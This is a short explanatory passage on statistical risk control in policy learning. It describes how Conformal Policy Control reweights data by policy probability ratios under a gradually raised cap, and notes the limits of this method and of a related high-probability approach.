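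*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the fact that a learner knows how its own policy has changed. If the safe policy takes an action 5% of the time and the new one would take it 20% of the time, each record of that action counts four times in the risk estimate. The method starts near the safe policy and gradually raises a cap on the ratio between the new and old probabilities, as long as every policy it has checked meets the risk limit after a conservative correction. It proceeds gradually because picking the boldest policy with an acceptable estimate would favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate. In a test on designing biological molecules, moderate risk control also improved the results, because the learner wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

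The guarantee covers the average risk across deployments. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims for the stronger guarantee that a given deployment is probably safe, but achieves it only in the limit of large samples. Capping the ratio also restricts exploration. No finite cap permits an action that the safe policy never takes, so a robot whose safe policy always stays off the ramp could not use this method to find out whether the ramp is safe.
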